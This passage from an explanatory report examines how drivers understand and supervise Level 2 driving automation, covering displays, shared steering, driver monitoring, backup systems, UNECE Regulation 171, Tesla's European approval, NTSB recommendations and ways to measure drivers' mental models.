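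Trust rose by a median of one point out of ten between the first and last sessions with the fuller display, and did not rise with the basic one. Drivers also rated the fuller display as more demanding. Monsaingeon and colleagues consider the rise in trust a benefit, but it may also be a drawback, because the simulator study *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) found that people with higher trust in automation paid less attention to monitoring it.

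In this experiment, the display warned drivers before each kind of switch-off, 20 seconds ahead in bends but only 3 seconds ahead in fog. Real cars cannot always give such warnings. A car can measure fog or calculate that a bend is too sharp, but if it has not detected a stopped van, its display will probably show no problem. Carsten and Martens note that a system may indicate that it has detected the lane markings and still drive out of its lane.

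A display that misses many failures could even make supervision worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers without a display deal with 70 out of 100 failures. With one, they deal with 95% of the failures it warns them about, but they have come to depend on it and deal with only 30% of the rest. If the display gives a warning for 90 of the 100 failures, the number that drivers fail to deal with falls from 30 to

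90 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.70 = 11.5

If it gives a warning for only 50, the number rises to

50 × 0.05 + 50 × 0.70 = 37.5

With these figures, the display does more harm than good unless it covers at least 62% of failures.

### Explaining why the car acted

Explanations are meant to correct drivers' false beliefs about what the car is responding to. If a car gives the message "slowing for the vehicle ahead" at a red light, the driver can infer that it may not stop for a red light when there is no vehicle ahead.

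Most of the recent evidence comes from passengers in simulated driverless cars. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, gave 39 people three virtual-reality rides of about four minutes each. On one ride, the spoken explanations used vague terms, with "road user" for every pedestrian and "traffic sign" for every traffic light. On the other two, the explanations were detailed enough to reveal when the car had misidentified something, for example by mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist. None of these mistakes affected the driving. Participants rated their feelings from 1 to 7.

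| Explanations | Felt safe | Felt anxious | Wanted to take control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.9 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Detailed, 1 of 22 wrong | 4.9 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Detailed, 12 of 24 wrong | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

People were significantly more anxious when half of the detailed explanations were wrong than on either of the other rides. But they did not feel significantly safer with detailed explanations than with vague ones, even when almost all the details were right. The paper's abstract suggests they did, but the two averages are almost identical.

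Mistakes in explanations can also change what people think of the driving itself. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman and Kirsh (2024) tested 232 people in a simulated driving study where the car always drove the same way. When its explanations contained errors, people rated its driving ability lower and were less comfortable relying on it. A fuller account, *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), adds that comfort was middling to low even when every explanation was correct.

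Anxiety about harmless mistakes is unpleasant for a passenger with nothing to do, but it could be useful in a Level 2 driver, who has to supervise the car. One of Omeiza and colleagues' participants wanted to look at the buildings but kept checking the car's decisions because so many explanations were wrong. Eye tracking gives this some support. On the ride with the most errors, participants' gaze stayed closer than on the other two rides to that of a researcher who had watched the lane ahead. However, each ride followed a different route, and the comparison depends on one researcher's eye movements.

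A correct explanation doesn't prove that the car understands the road, either. In this experiment, a separate program produced the explanations. When its first attempt was wrong, it used the simulator's record of what was on the road, and the researchers then edited the explanations. A production car has no such record, but its explanations could still come from a different program from the one that drives. Explanations also accompany actions, and a car that has not detected a van takes no action to explain.

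### Steering together

Automatic steering can give drivers the impression that they are no longer needed. Carsten and Martens argue that people who stop controlling the car tend to stop monitoring it too. They cite a 2012 simulator experiment in which people whose car handled both steering and speed chose to watch a video for 43% of their time on the motorway. They also write that holding the wheel of a car that steers itself makes little sense from a driver's point of view.

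One response is to make the driver and the car steer together. In many cars, lane centring switches off when the driver turns the wheel. *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* argues that this all-or-nothing arrangement gives drivers the impression that the car can replace them. It compares shared steering to riding a horse, where the rider uses the reins to show the horse where to go. In a simple version, the motor applies a turning force to the wheel of

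force = K × (angle the car wants − angle the driver holds)

K is the stiffness of the system. If K is 0.1 newton-metres per degree and the driver holds the wheel 10 degrees from where the car would put it, the driver feels a gentle pull of 1 newton-metre. If K is 0.5, the pull is 5 newton-metres, which is much harder to resist. Engineers have to choose between weak guidance and steering that strongly resists the driver. The driver can feel the difference between their steering and the car's without looking away from the road, which is an advantage over a display.

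Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed 1,260 owners of four makes of car. At the time, Ford's and Nissan's systems allowed shared steering, while Tesla's and General Motors' did not. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners of cars with shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would leave the wheel alone when the situation looked worrying.

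These are stated intentions, and people who buy a Ford may differ from people who buy a Tesla. Most owners of every make believed that their own car shared the steering, so their understanding of the design is unlikely to explain the difference. Perhaps steering with the car creates a habit that does not depend on understanding the design. IIHS recommends shared steering in its *Partial Driving Automation Safeguards* (2024) because a system that switches off whenever the driver steers may discourage drivers from staying physically involved.

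Shared steering gives no warning about braking, though. As a car approaches a stopped van in its lane, the driver and the system both hold the wheel straight, so the driver feels no disagreement through the wheel.

### Restricting where the system works

Geofencing uses a map and the car's position to prevent a system from working outside approved roads, so drivers no longer have to remember which roads are suitable. Carsten and Martens point out that manuals often list such limits but the car lets drivers ignore them. They believe geofencing could have prevented the 2016 Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in which a driver was using Autopilot on a road with junctions that the system could not handle safely.

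Besides using maps, designers can prevent a low-speed system from switching on at high speeds, or have a car with suitable sensors check for lane markings before it starts to steer. Both measures make the driver's belief that "if it switches on, it works here" more accurate without any teaching.

A driver may take permission to use a system on a road to mean that it can handle everything on that road. Both fatal BlueCruise crashes happened on motorways that Ford had approved for hands-free driving, one of them in roadworks. Drivers must also notice when the system stops operating at the edge of the approved area, and some of Singer and Jenness's participants were slow to respond when it did.

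### What a driver monitoring system can observe

Driver monitoring systems check whether drivers are supervising the car, whereas the measures so far try to keep drivers involved or correct what they believe about it. IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* reports that most systems use sensors in the steering wheel or a camera facing the driver.

The simplest sensor measures the turning force on the wheel. Tesla's Autopilot relied on this alone during the month-long study of 14 new users described in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. The sensor can detect a hand pulling on the wheel, but not whether the driver is reading a phone. A camera can estimate where the driver's head is pointing, whether the eyelids are open and, with good enough images, where the eyes are looking. Software then compares these measurements with a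 time limit to determine whether to give a warning.

The time limits also affect drivers' beliefs. Carsten and Martens recorded how four then-current cars responded when drivers let go of the wheel.

| Car | First visual warning | First sound | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW 7 Series | 4 seconds | 25–40 seconds | Automatic steering switched off with the sound |
| Volvo V90 | 12 seconds | 17 seconds | The system switched off after 22 seconds |
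| Mercedes E-Class | 30 seconds | 1 minute | The car eventually stopped in its lane |
| Tesla Model S | About 3 minutes | 15 seconds later | The car braked and blocked automatic steering for the rest of the drive |

At 110 km/h, a car travels about 120 metres before a hands-off warning that comes after 4 seconds, and 5.5 kilometres before one that comes after 3 minutes. A Tesla driver who had not read the manual could reasonably have concluded that letting go was fine, whereas a BMW driver would soon have learned otherwise. Manufacturers have since changed their systems, but drivers can still take the absence of a warning as permission.

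Carsten and Martens want Level 2 systems to require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel almost continuously. They also want the systems to respond unpleasantly when drivers ignore warnings, for example by slowing the car or steering less smoothly. They admit that drivers may not find this very acceptable. A system that a driver bought for relaxation would be quite demanding to use.

Better cameras would solve some problems, such as Ford's monitor failing to detect what was probably a phone in front of the windscreen. But no camera can detect whether the driver expects to have to act. Even a perfect gaze tracker would have classed most of the drivers who crashed on the Swedish test track as attentive in the final seconds, though many of them were still waiting for the car to act.

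A driver-monitoring system might detect indirect signs that the driver intends to leave the braking to the car, such as a foot that stays on the floor as a hazard approaches. A warning would then come late, and a driver with a relaxed foot may still intend to brake.

### Automation as a backup to a human driver

In *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020), researchers at Delft University of Technology instead used monitoring so that the person drives and the automation takes over only when the person is distracted. Drivers then don't need to predict what the automation will miss, as long as they keep driving as if it were not there.

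The 91 participants, all students, each made one drive of less than three minutes in a desktop simulator. To distract them, the researchers gave them a memory task on a laptop to one side. Two groups supervised a Level 2 system, one with a hand on the wheel and one without. A third group drove with no automation. The other four groups drove by hand with a backup system that steered the car to the centre of the lane and gradually slowed it down if an eye tracker detected that they had looked away for too long.

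For two of these four groups, the backup took over only if the car was also about to leave the road or hit something. The dashboard showed some participants when the backup was active, while the others believed they were driving an ordinary car.

Participants encountered a fallen tree in the road after about a minute and a stalled motorcycle after about two. The researchers programmed the automation not to respond to either. They excluded two participants from the analysis.

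| | Supervising | Driving with a backup | Driving without automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time distracted | 75% | 54% | 53% |
| Hazards the driver did not try to avoid | 16 of 52 | 3 of 102 | Not reported |
| Collisions | Not reported | 45 of 102 | 0 of 24 |

Cabrall and colleagues emphasise that people failed to respond to 31% of hazards when supervising and only 3% when driving with a backup, but they measured the two figures differently. For supervisors, they checked the recorded data for steering or braking, while for the backup groups, the experimenter noted whether people seemed to be trying to avoid the hazards they hit.

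The collision results are much less favourable to the backup. Drivers with a backup had a collision in 44% of their encounters with a hazard, while those without automation had none, although they were distracted for about as much of the time. In 19 of the 45 collisions, the driver tried to avoid the hazard but could not get control back from the car. Cabrall and colleagues attribute another 18 to technical malfunctions.

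A software error had also doubled the planned time limits. Drivers whom the monitor had classed as distracted had to look at the road for four seconds, rather than two, before it classed them as attentive again. The tree appeared only about five seconds ahead and the motorcycle about two, so even the planned limit could have been too slow for the motorcycle. The experiment shows that a backup must return control very quickly, or a driver who looks up in time may still be unable to steer.

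The more selective backup was in control 17% of the time, compared with 56% for the version that responded to gaze alone. Cabrall and colleagues conclude that the selective version reduced unnecessary interventions without making driving less safe, because cars spent no more time off the road. Yet 20 of the 25 drivers with the selective version hit the tree, compared with 10 of the 26 with the gaze-only version. The malfunctions may explain some of this difference, and cars with the gaze-only version also travelled more slowly, but the difference is still a reason to doubt the conclusion about safety.

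Holding the wheel seemed to help supervisors at first. Only 2 of the 13 with a hand on the wheel failed to respond to the tree, compared with 10 of the 13 without. For the motorcycle, 2 in each group failed to respond. On the Swedish test track, holding the wheel made no clear difference. Drivers there had taken a class on their duty to intervene, whereas some of the Delft students may not have been sure they were allowed to steer until they had experienced the first hazard.

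### Whether to rely on supervision at all

Cabrall and colleagues think people are probably inadequate supervisors of today's automation. Their case resembles Bainbridge's argument about plant operators. They add that drivers are attentive more often than not, so it would make more sense to help them when their attention fails than to replace them as drivers and ask them to watch.

The alternative is to improve supervision with the measures above. Drivers value automation, and IIHS found that they appear to prefer features that keep them engaged in driving. Shared steering, clearer warnings and better cameras would preserve most of the convenience of automation. These measures could also be deployed sooner than a backup system that must determine within a second or two whether to take control from the driver.

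Both arrangements depend on one partner catching the other's mistakes. The crash rate is roughly

how often the one in charge makes a dangerous mistake × the share of those mistakes that the other misses

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a car makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and its supervisor misses 1 in 50, causing one crash every 500,000 miles. Engineers then cut the car's mistakes to one every 100,000 miles, but the supervisor has less reason to pay attention and now misses 1 in 10. The crash rate only halves, to one every million miles, even though the car makes a tenth as many mistakes. The best argument for using a machine as the backup is that it does not get bored when mistakes become rare.

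Drivers may become more careless if they know a backup system will rescue them. Cabrall and colleagues tried to prevent this by hiding the backup, but people were distracted about equally often whether or not they could see its status. The drive lasted under three minutes, though, which left little time for carelessness to become a habit. Hiding the backup would also be hard once an owner had felt it take the wheel several times, and it would conflict with Carsten and Martens's view that drivers should know what the car is doing.

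The two approaches are closer in practice than this suggests. *Evaluating Shared Control in Real-World Conditions* describes a real car that a person drives manually, but that a monitor can switch to shared steering or full automation in dangerous situations. The sharpest disagreement is over hands-free Level 2 driving, where the person only watches. Carsten and Martens think hands-off driving is incompatible with a duty to pay attention, and that the easiest system to understand would switch on only when the driver can safely attend to something else.

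A car that reliably braked for stopped vehicles would be safer whether the person drove with automation as a backup or supervised while the automation drove, and a driver who expected it to brake would be right. Until carmakers can provide that, someone has to watch for stopped vehicles. The Delft results suggest that people are more likely to watch the road when they are driving, but they do not yet suggest that an automated backup makes them safer.

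## What regulators and rating bodies require

At Level 2, the law in both Europe and the United States leaves the driver responsible for watching for stopped vehicles. European regulators also specify how the car must help the driver do this, and an authority checks the design before the car goes on sale. The United States has no equivalent. Two rating bodies, Euro NCAP and IIHS, publish criteria that are stricter in some respects, but carmakers don't have to meet them.

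### UN Regulation No. 171

The main European text is *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), issued by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules many countries outside Europe also apply. It came into force on 22 September 2024 and covers "driver control assistance systems", which UNECE equates with Level 2. A carmaker submits a vehicle and its documents to a national authority for approval, and other countries that apply the regulation recognise the approval.

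UNECE warns in the introduction that the better a system is, the more drivers will trust it and the less they will supervise it. The requirements address several of the mistaken beliefs described in earlier sections.

To prevent mode confusion, the car must show whether the system is active or on standby. If the car also has a Level 3 system, it must not use a similar indication for that system. When the driver switches the system off, the car must not automatically switch to another system that keeps the car moving, such as cruise control. If the driver brakes harder than the system, the system must stop controlling the speed until the driver takes a separate action. This rule matches what most respondents to Kim and colleagues' survey already believed.

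The car must also warn the driver about any limit it detects ahead. If it cannot detect a limit, the carmaker must convince the authority that this is safe. Drivers must have free access to a non-technical explanation of the system's capabilities and limits. A manual that left out a limit like the 65 mph one in Ford's cruise control would be hard to reconcile with this requirement.

UNECE requirements differ in how an authority checks them. UNECE uses "shall" for what a system must always do, "shall aim to" for what it may not always achieve, and "shall be designed to" for what is easier to verify from the design than from performance. The interface "shall be designed not to cause" mode confusion, so an authority can approve a display without finding out whether drivers know which mode they are in.

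The rules on driver monitoring are more precise. The car must track the driver's hands and gaze, and respond within set times when the driver looks away from the road.

| Latest time after looking away | What the car must do | Distance covered at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask the driver to look at the road | 153 m |
| 8 seconds | Repeat the request more strongly, with a sound or vibration | 244 m |
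| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take over at least the steering | 397 m |
| 18 seconds | Start bringing the car to a stop | 550 m |

A driver who looked down when the van in the opening example came into view, 150 metres ahead, could hit it just before the first request was due. Mütze (2024) argued for a shorter limit in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* while delegates were still finalising the rules. Mütze is an automation specialist at the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group in Brussels.

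Drivers may take their hands off the wheel for up to 5 seconds, or 10 if the car can confirm that they are watching the road. The Tesla that Carsten and Martens recorded allowed about three minutes. But on the Swedish test track, reminders to hold the wheel did not reduce the number of crashes.

Under UNECE rules, a driver who has looked away counts as attentive again after looking at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds. Ford's monitor in the San Antonio crash used the same figure and a similar 5-second limit. UNECE also requires carmakers to have a strategy for repeated short glances. Ford's monitor had no such strategy, though UNECE does not specify how many glances are too many.

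UNECE acknowledges that monitoring cannot directly detect "cognitive disengagement", when a driver faces the road but is thinking about something else.

### Hands-free driving and manoeuvres the car starts itself

The original regulation prohibited hands-free driving and allowed a car to change lanes only if the driver had ordered or confirmed it. UNECE has since relaxed both restrictions in the 01 and 02 series of amendments.

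| | Original text | 01 series | 02 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-free driving | No | On motorways | On motorways |
| Manoeuvres the car starts itself, such as overtaking | No | On motorways, but not in hands-free driving | Hands-free on motorways, hands on the wheel on other roads |

According to a notice from the United Nations (2025), the 01 series became binding on 26 September 2025, six months after countries were notified, as none had objected. UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records the adoption of the 02 series, which had the same six-month objection period and so was not yet binding at the start of December 2026.

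The 01 series added safeguards, set out in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025). The car must show whether it may start manoeuvres by itself or only after the driver confirms them. It must give the driver time to refuse a manoeuvre, and may not start one in the seven seconds after prompting the driver to look at the road. For hands-free driving, designers must generally assume that a driver needs at least one second to respond to a warning and take hold of the wheel.

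Carmakers must also show that a car with either of the new features can avoid a collision in certain situations, including when the vehicle ahead suddenly changes lanes. This safeguard matters more in the opening example, because that is how the driver comes upon the stopped van.

If the car can start manoeuvres by itself, it must also prompt the driver, when it is parked, to confirm that they have read and understood the information about the system. The prompt must appear at least once a month, or every three months if the car can tell its users apart. This would reach some borrowers and second-hand buyers whom a dealer never sees. But a driver can confirm without reading the information, so confirmation is poor evidence of understanding.

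One change makes the brake pedal less predictable. If the driver's braking slows the car by no more than 30 km/h within two seconds, the car may now resume speed control without further input from the driver. Someone who brakes lightly on the approach to roadworks may feel the car gradually speed up again. Because the rule allows but does not require this, two approved cars can respond differently to the same press of the pedal. Kim and colleagues had asked for more consistent rules.

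Some governments questioned the pace of these changes. UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records a January 2026 meeting at which China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the group drafting the amendments replied that each version added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems in the last one, but supplied no evidence about safety. Norway's representative also worried that the new features might bring assistance too close to automated driving.

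*Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review commissioned by Britain's Department for Transport, covers 59 academic studies of Level 2 systems published since 2017. It concludes that drivers had a limited understanding of their responsibilities and the systems' capabilities, and often overestimated how well the systems would perform in bad conditions and complex situations. Findings on workload and engagement were mixed, and few of the studies came from the UK.

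The review also warns policymakers not to rely too heavily on this research when they consider cars that start manoeuvres themselves, because such cars may affect attention differently. This gap in the evidence is partly unavoidable, since researchers cannot study everyday use of a feature until some country allows it on the road. They could still test it in simulators and on tracks, or study drivers in countries that already allow it.

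### Tesla's approval in Europe

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) went beyond what Regulation 171 allowed, so Tesla applied for an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, which covers new technology that does not fit existing rules. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, granted an approval that was at first valid only in the Netherlands. Ford had already used Article 39 to get BlueCruise approved for hands-free motorway driving.

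Other EU countries can recognise the Dutch approval individually. ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* describes some of the first to do so. By October 2026, seven EU countries had cleared the system, according to AUTO BILD's *Bekommt Teslas FSD (überwacht) die EU-Zustimmung?*. EU-wide approval needs a majority in a committee of member states. Germany's transport minister supports it, Stan (2026) reports in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*. The committee may vote on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

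RDW tested Tesla's FSD Supervised for more than 18 months. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* argues that continuous, strict monitoring of the driver makes the system at least as safe as other driver assistance systems. Such monitoring should reduce long looks away from the road, which are dangerous. However, RDW compares the system with other driver assistance systems, not with manual driving, and the IIHS study of Nissan and BMW cars did not find lower crash rates with Level 2 systems. Monitoring also does little to help when a driver watches a hazard and waits for the car to act.

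Speed has been another point of dispute. Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that RDW approved a change in November that cuts how far the system may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%. Regulation 171 does not let drivers set a default margin above the limit the car has detected. ETSC wrote in mid-2026 that Sweden might oppose EU-wide recognition because of how the system handles speed limits.

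Tesla pressed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a €365,000 bill, according to emails obtained by Reuters and described in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026). ETSC also cites a Reuters report that Tesla gave European regulators misleading safety data. Neither report proves that RDW reached the wrong conclusion, but both are reasons to publish the evidence.

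ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* explains that if the EU authorises the system, the European Commission must propose changes to Regulation 171 to accommodate it. A closed committee voting on Tesla's system would therefore in effect be deciding which rules the EU seeks for every carmaker. The EU has no central agency to investigate crashes involving these systems, and ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) calls for one.

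### The United States

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no authority approves a model before it goes on sale. The vehicles must meet federal safety standards, but none of these sets a minimum performance for Level 2 systems or driver monitoring. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said that carmakers "are left to create and test to their own standards". She added that a car could get the government's five-star safety rating without any technology to prevent collisions.

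NHTSA can act after problems appear by collecting crash reports, investigating defects and ordering recalls. In December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's warnings and checks on the driver. This approach lets NHTSA respond to what drivers actually do, which an authority reviewing a design can only predict. But it must wait until a system has been on the road for some time, and it depends on carmakers finding out about crashes, which Ford was slow to do in both BlueCruise cases.

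In letters dated 14 April 2026, NTSB (2026) made six recommendations based on the two BlueCruise crashes.

| To | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds based on what each system can do |
| NHTSA | Require cars to notify their maker of serious crashes |
| NHTSA | Require cars to record more data about the automation, including alerts and faults |
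| NHTSA | Require monitors that add up short glances, recognise when a driver is looking at a phone held in front of the road, and give alerts soon enough to keep looks away short |
| Ford | Make the same improvements to its own monitors |
| Ford | Allow BlueCruise to run only with automatic emergency braking switched on, and reduce how far it can exceed the speed limit |

The first two improvements to monitoring match what went wrong in San Antonio and what probably went wrong in Philadelphia. The six recommendations do not specifically include having Ford tell drivers about the cruise control's 65 mph limit. The recommendation on maximum speeds could make that unnecessary, because drivers would have less to remember if BlueCruise worked only at speeds where it could respond to a stopped vehicle.

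The NTSB cannot compel anyone to act on its recommendations. It asked for replies within 90 days, by 13 July 2026, but a reply need not promise any action. In the same letters, it closed three 2017 recommendations on data recording and reporting with the status "unacceptable action". It closed two 2020 recommendations on driver monitoring with the status "acceptable action", but replaced them with the more specific request in the table because there was still no federal requirement.

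### Euro NCAP and IIHS

Euro NCAP, the European programme best known for its crash-test stars, sets clearer limits on distraction than Regulation 171.

| | One long look away | Repeated short looks away | Look at the road needed to reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | Warning within 5 seconds | Carmaker must have a strategy | At least 0.2 seconds |
| Euro NCAP | Warning after 3 seconds | Warning after a total of 10 seconds within 30 | 2 seconds |

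The San Antonio driver looked away from the road for at least 10 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. In the final five seconds, he never looked back at the road for more than 0.4 seconds at a time, so a monitor that met Euro NCAP's rule would probably have warned him about his repeated glances away.

Euro NCAP grades assistance systems on how much they help and how well they keep the driver involved. In 2020, it gave the Tesla Model 3 a score of 87 out of 100 for assistance but only 36 for driver engagement. It criticised the name Autopilot for suggesting full automation. A high assistance score cannot make up for a poor engagement score, which is a sensible rule if people become less watchful when the system drives well.

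For a good rating from the IIHS, a partial automation system must monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, and give a visual and an audible alert within 10 seconds if the driver looks away or isn't ready to steer. Within 20 seconds, it must add a third kind of alert or start slowing the car. The driver must start or confirm every lane change, and the system must not switch off when the driver makes a small steering correction. It must not operate if the driver is not wearing a seat belt or has turned off automatic emergency braking.

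IIHS released the first ratings in March 2024. It rated none of the 14 systems good, one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, including BlueCruise.

IIHS lets the driver look away for longer than Euro NCAP does before the first alert, so neither set of criteria is stricter in every respect. Both organisations also disagree with UNECE about manoeuvres. UNECE's 01 and 02 series let a car start a lane change if the driver does not refuse, whereas IIHS wants the driver to make the decision. Confirming each lane change may help keep the driver involved, but it could also become a habit.

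Ratings can change faster than regulations, and carmakers like to advertise good ratings. But a poor rating does not stop anyone from selling or buying a car. It also doesn't help people who rent or borrow a car without seeing its rating.

### Names and advertising

Regulation 171 forbids carmakers to describe a system in a way that misleads customers about its abilities, limits or level of automation. UNECE adds in the regulation's introduction that carmakers should not use terms that national authorities consider misleading. Names influence what drivers expect before they first use a system, but each country largely decides for itself which names are misleading.

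The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it an offence to use certain restricted terms for a vehicle that the government has not authorised as self-driving, or to market such a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself safely. But in March 2026 the Department for Transport noted that the Act's relevant provisions on self-driving technologies were not yet in effect. Its evidence review suggests working with carmakers on clearer advertising in the meantime.

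A California law that took effect in 2023 bans names and marketing that would lead a reasonable person to believe that a partly automated car is autonomous. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles had begun a separate case against Tesla in 2022. In December 2025, it ruled that the company had used the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" deceptively, and threatened a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars. By then, Tesla had added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving". In February 2026, the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and it did not impose the suspension.

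In March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 crashed shortly after its driver-assistance system had been in use, killing three people. The following month, China's industry ministry told carmakers to call such systems driver assistance and not to advertise them as "autonomous driving" or "smart driving". Xiaomi then replaced "smart driving" with "assisted driving" in the name of its system.

Tesla's European application had a similar result without a court case. The company needed approval to sell the system, which gave it a strong reason to compromise on the name, and it offered to change the name as member states prepared to vote. The system is now called "Tesla Assisted Driving".

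A more modest name should help people who have not yet used the system, but it is less likely to change the minds of owners who have watched the car drive well for months. Renaming alone may also do little to change the behavior of drivers who know they must supervise but expect the car to act first.

### Whether the driver can fairly be responsible

All these rules leave the driver responsible at Level 2. UNECE describes the system as assisting drivers and never replacing them. The philosophical theory of meaningful human control offers a way to test whether it is reasonable to hold the driver responsible.

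The phrase "meaningful human control" came from debates about autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for it. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people involved. A car that ignores a van, for example, does not respond to its driver's wish to avoid hitting the van. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for it.

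UNECE writes that safe use of the system requires appropriate understanding, but that neither the regulation nor the authority can guarantee that drivers will read and understand the information. Drivers are responsible whether or not they do. Carney and colleagues found that many drivers do not understand the system, even among people who had owned their cars for six months.

In San Antonio, Ford knew about the cruise control's limit, but only the driver could brake, and his manual did not specifically mention the limit. With an end-to-end system, even the engineers may not know which stopped vehicles the car will miss.

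Defenders of driver responsibility can reply that drivers need to understand their duty, not how the machine works. Most drivers cannot explain how anti-lock brakes work, but they are still responsible for how they drive. The duty at Level 2 is simply to watch the road and brake if necessary, and nearly all of Singer and Jenness's participants understood it. A driver who is drunk or holding a phone, as the Philadelphia driver probably was, cannot blame a badly written manual.

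The rule is also practical because it gives anyone injured in a crash a clear person to claim against and gives drivers a reason to pay attention. If carmakers took over all responsibility, some drivers might watch the road even less. The rule does not necessarily excuse the carmaker, however. In August 2025, a Florida jury found a driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver was using Autopilot and had been reaching for his phone.

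This is a good argument for holding drivers responsible when they choose to stop watching. It is weaker when a driver watches the road, sees the van and waits a second too long because the car has braked smoothly for everything else. That driver knew the duty, but the car's behaviour made it harder to carry out. It seems fair for a carmaker to share responsibility for an expectation its car predictably creates, particularly if the company knew about a limit and did not explain it.

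The rule is also more convincing as a way to divide responsibility after a crash than as a reason to approve a system. UNECE accepts that a car may not be able to follow every traffic rule in every country, and writes that the driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for this". An authority cannot establish whether drivers actually compensate from the carmaker's documents or from tests without ordinary drivers.

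## Measuring drivers' understanding and testing it before approval

An authority would have to test drivers as well as cars to find out whether drivers compensate for a car's limitations. Researchers can already measure drivers' understanding in several ways, but the cheapest methods reveal the least about what a driver will do behind a stopped van.

### What each measure captures and misses

Researchers can use a questionnaire to ask thousands of people whether an automated car will brake for a van. Many questionnaires present statements to agree or disagree with. Monsaingeon and colleagues used 17, including 5 unscored distractors. Other questions are closer to the driver's real task. In the simulator study *Role of System Status Information in the Development of Trust and Mental Model*, Manser, Campbell and colleagues described traffic situations and asked people what they would do first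 and how they expected the car to respond. But people filling in a form have time to think, and the question itself alerts them to the hazard.

Researchers also need to know the right answers, which can be hard to establish. *Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies* (Pradhan, Pai and colleagues, 2021) collected the limits of adaptive cruise control listed in ten owner's manuals. Subaru's manual listed 35 and Mazda's 13, and two manuals had no entry about stationary vehicles or objects. A short list may mean a better system or a less thorough manual. *Knowledge of and Trust in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2021), which surveyed drivers in the United States and Canada, counted common limits as real even if a car's manual left them out. A researcher who relied only on the manual could mark a driver wrong for correctly doubting that the car would stop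 for a stationary vehicle.

Interviews can bring out beliefs that nobody thought to put on a questionnaire. Their main weakness is that people answer in hindsight, as drivers did when they explained their crashes on the Swedish test track.

When people think aloud, as Norman asked his calculator users to do, researchers can record what they expect before they know the outcome. The method suits slow tasks such as learning the controls. But nobody can describe their reasoning in the last three seconds before a collision, and having to talk about the road may make people watch it more closely than usual.

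Eye trackers are fast enough, but they measure where drivers look, not what they expect. Sensors that detect physical activity have a similar problem. In *Development of a Modular Tool for Safety Assessments of Human-Machine-Interaction*, Wiggerich considers them insufficient at Level 2 because a driver who is supervising properly may not be physically controlling the car.

Drivers' willingness to do other tasks while driving is an indirect sign of how much they rely on the system. DeGuzman and Donmez asked people how likely they would be to do various tasks with no assistance, with one assistance function on, and with both on. The answers only report intentions. Observing real behaviour is better but still ambiguous, since a driver may put down a phone because the traffic looks heavy, regardless of what they believe about the car.

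Staged events measure whether the driver steps in and how soon, which matters most for safety, but they are much worse at showing why. A driver who hits an obstacle may have expected the car to brake, looked away or reacted slowly. Some researchers also ask drivers for their own assessment. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, participants in a simulator answered yes or no to whether a malfunction had been controllable. Their answers record how controllable the event felt, which may differ from how well they handled it.

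In a simulator, the researcher can pause the drive just as the van appears, blank the screen and ask the driver what the car is about to do. This measures the driver's expectation at that moment, but it also shows the driver what the researcher is interested in. Campbell, Manser and Fincannon, in *Mental Models in Automated Vehicles*, recommend using a range of measures and repeating them, because mental models change with information, feedback and experience.

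### Tracing errors back to beliefs

Mistakes with the controls can also be evidence of what a driver believes. Pradhan and colleagues propose a way to trace each mistake back to its possible causes. This is the reverse of the formal methods for finding mode confusion, which start with a driver's beliefs and search for the errors they could produce.

An analyst can model a typical adaptive cruise control as a machine with five states: off, on but not engaged, engaged with no vehicle ahead, engaged behind another vehicle, and overridden while the driver presses the accelerator. The model has 17 possible transitions, including those in which the state stays the same. For each transition, the analyst lists what the driver should do, what the driver might do instead, and why.

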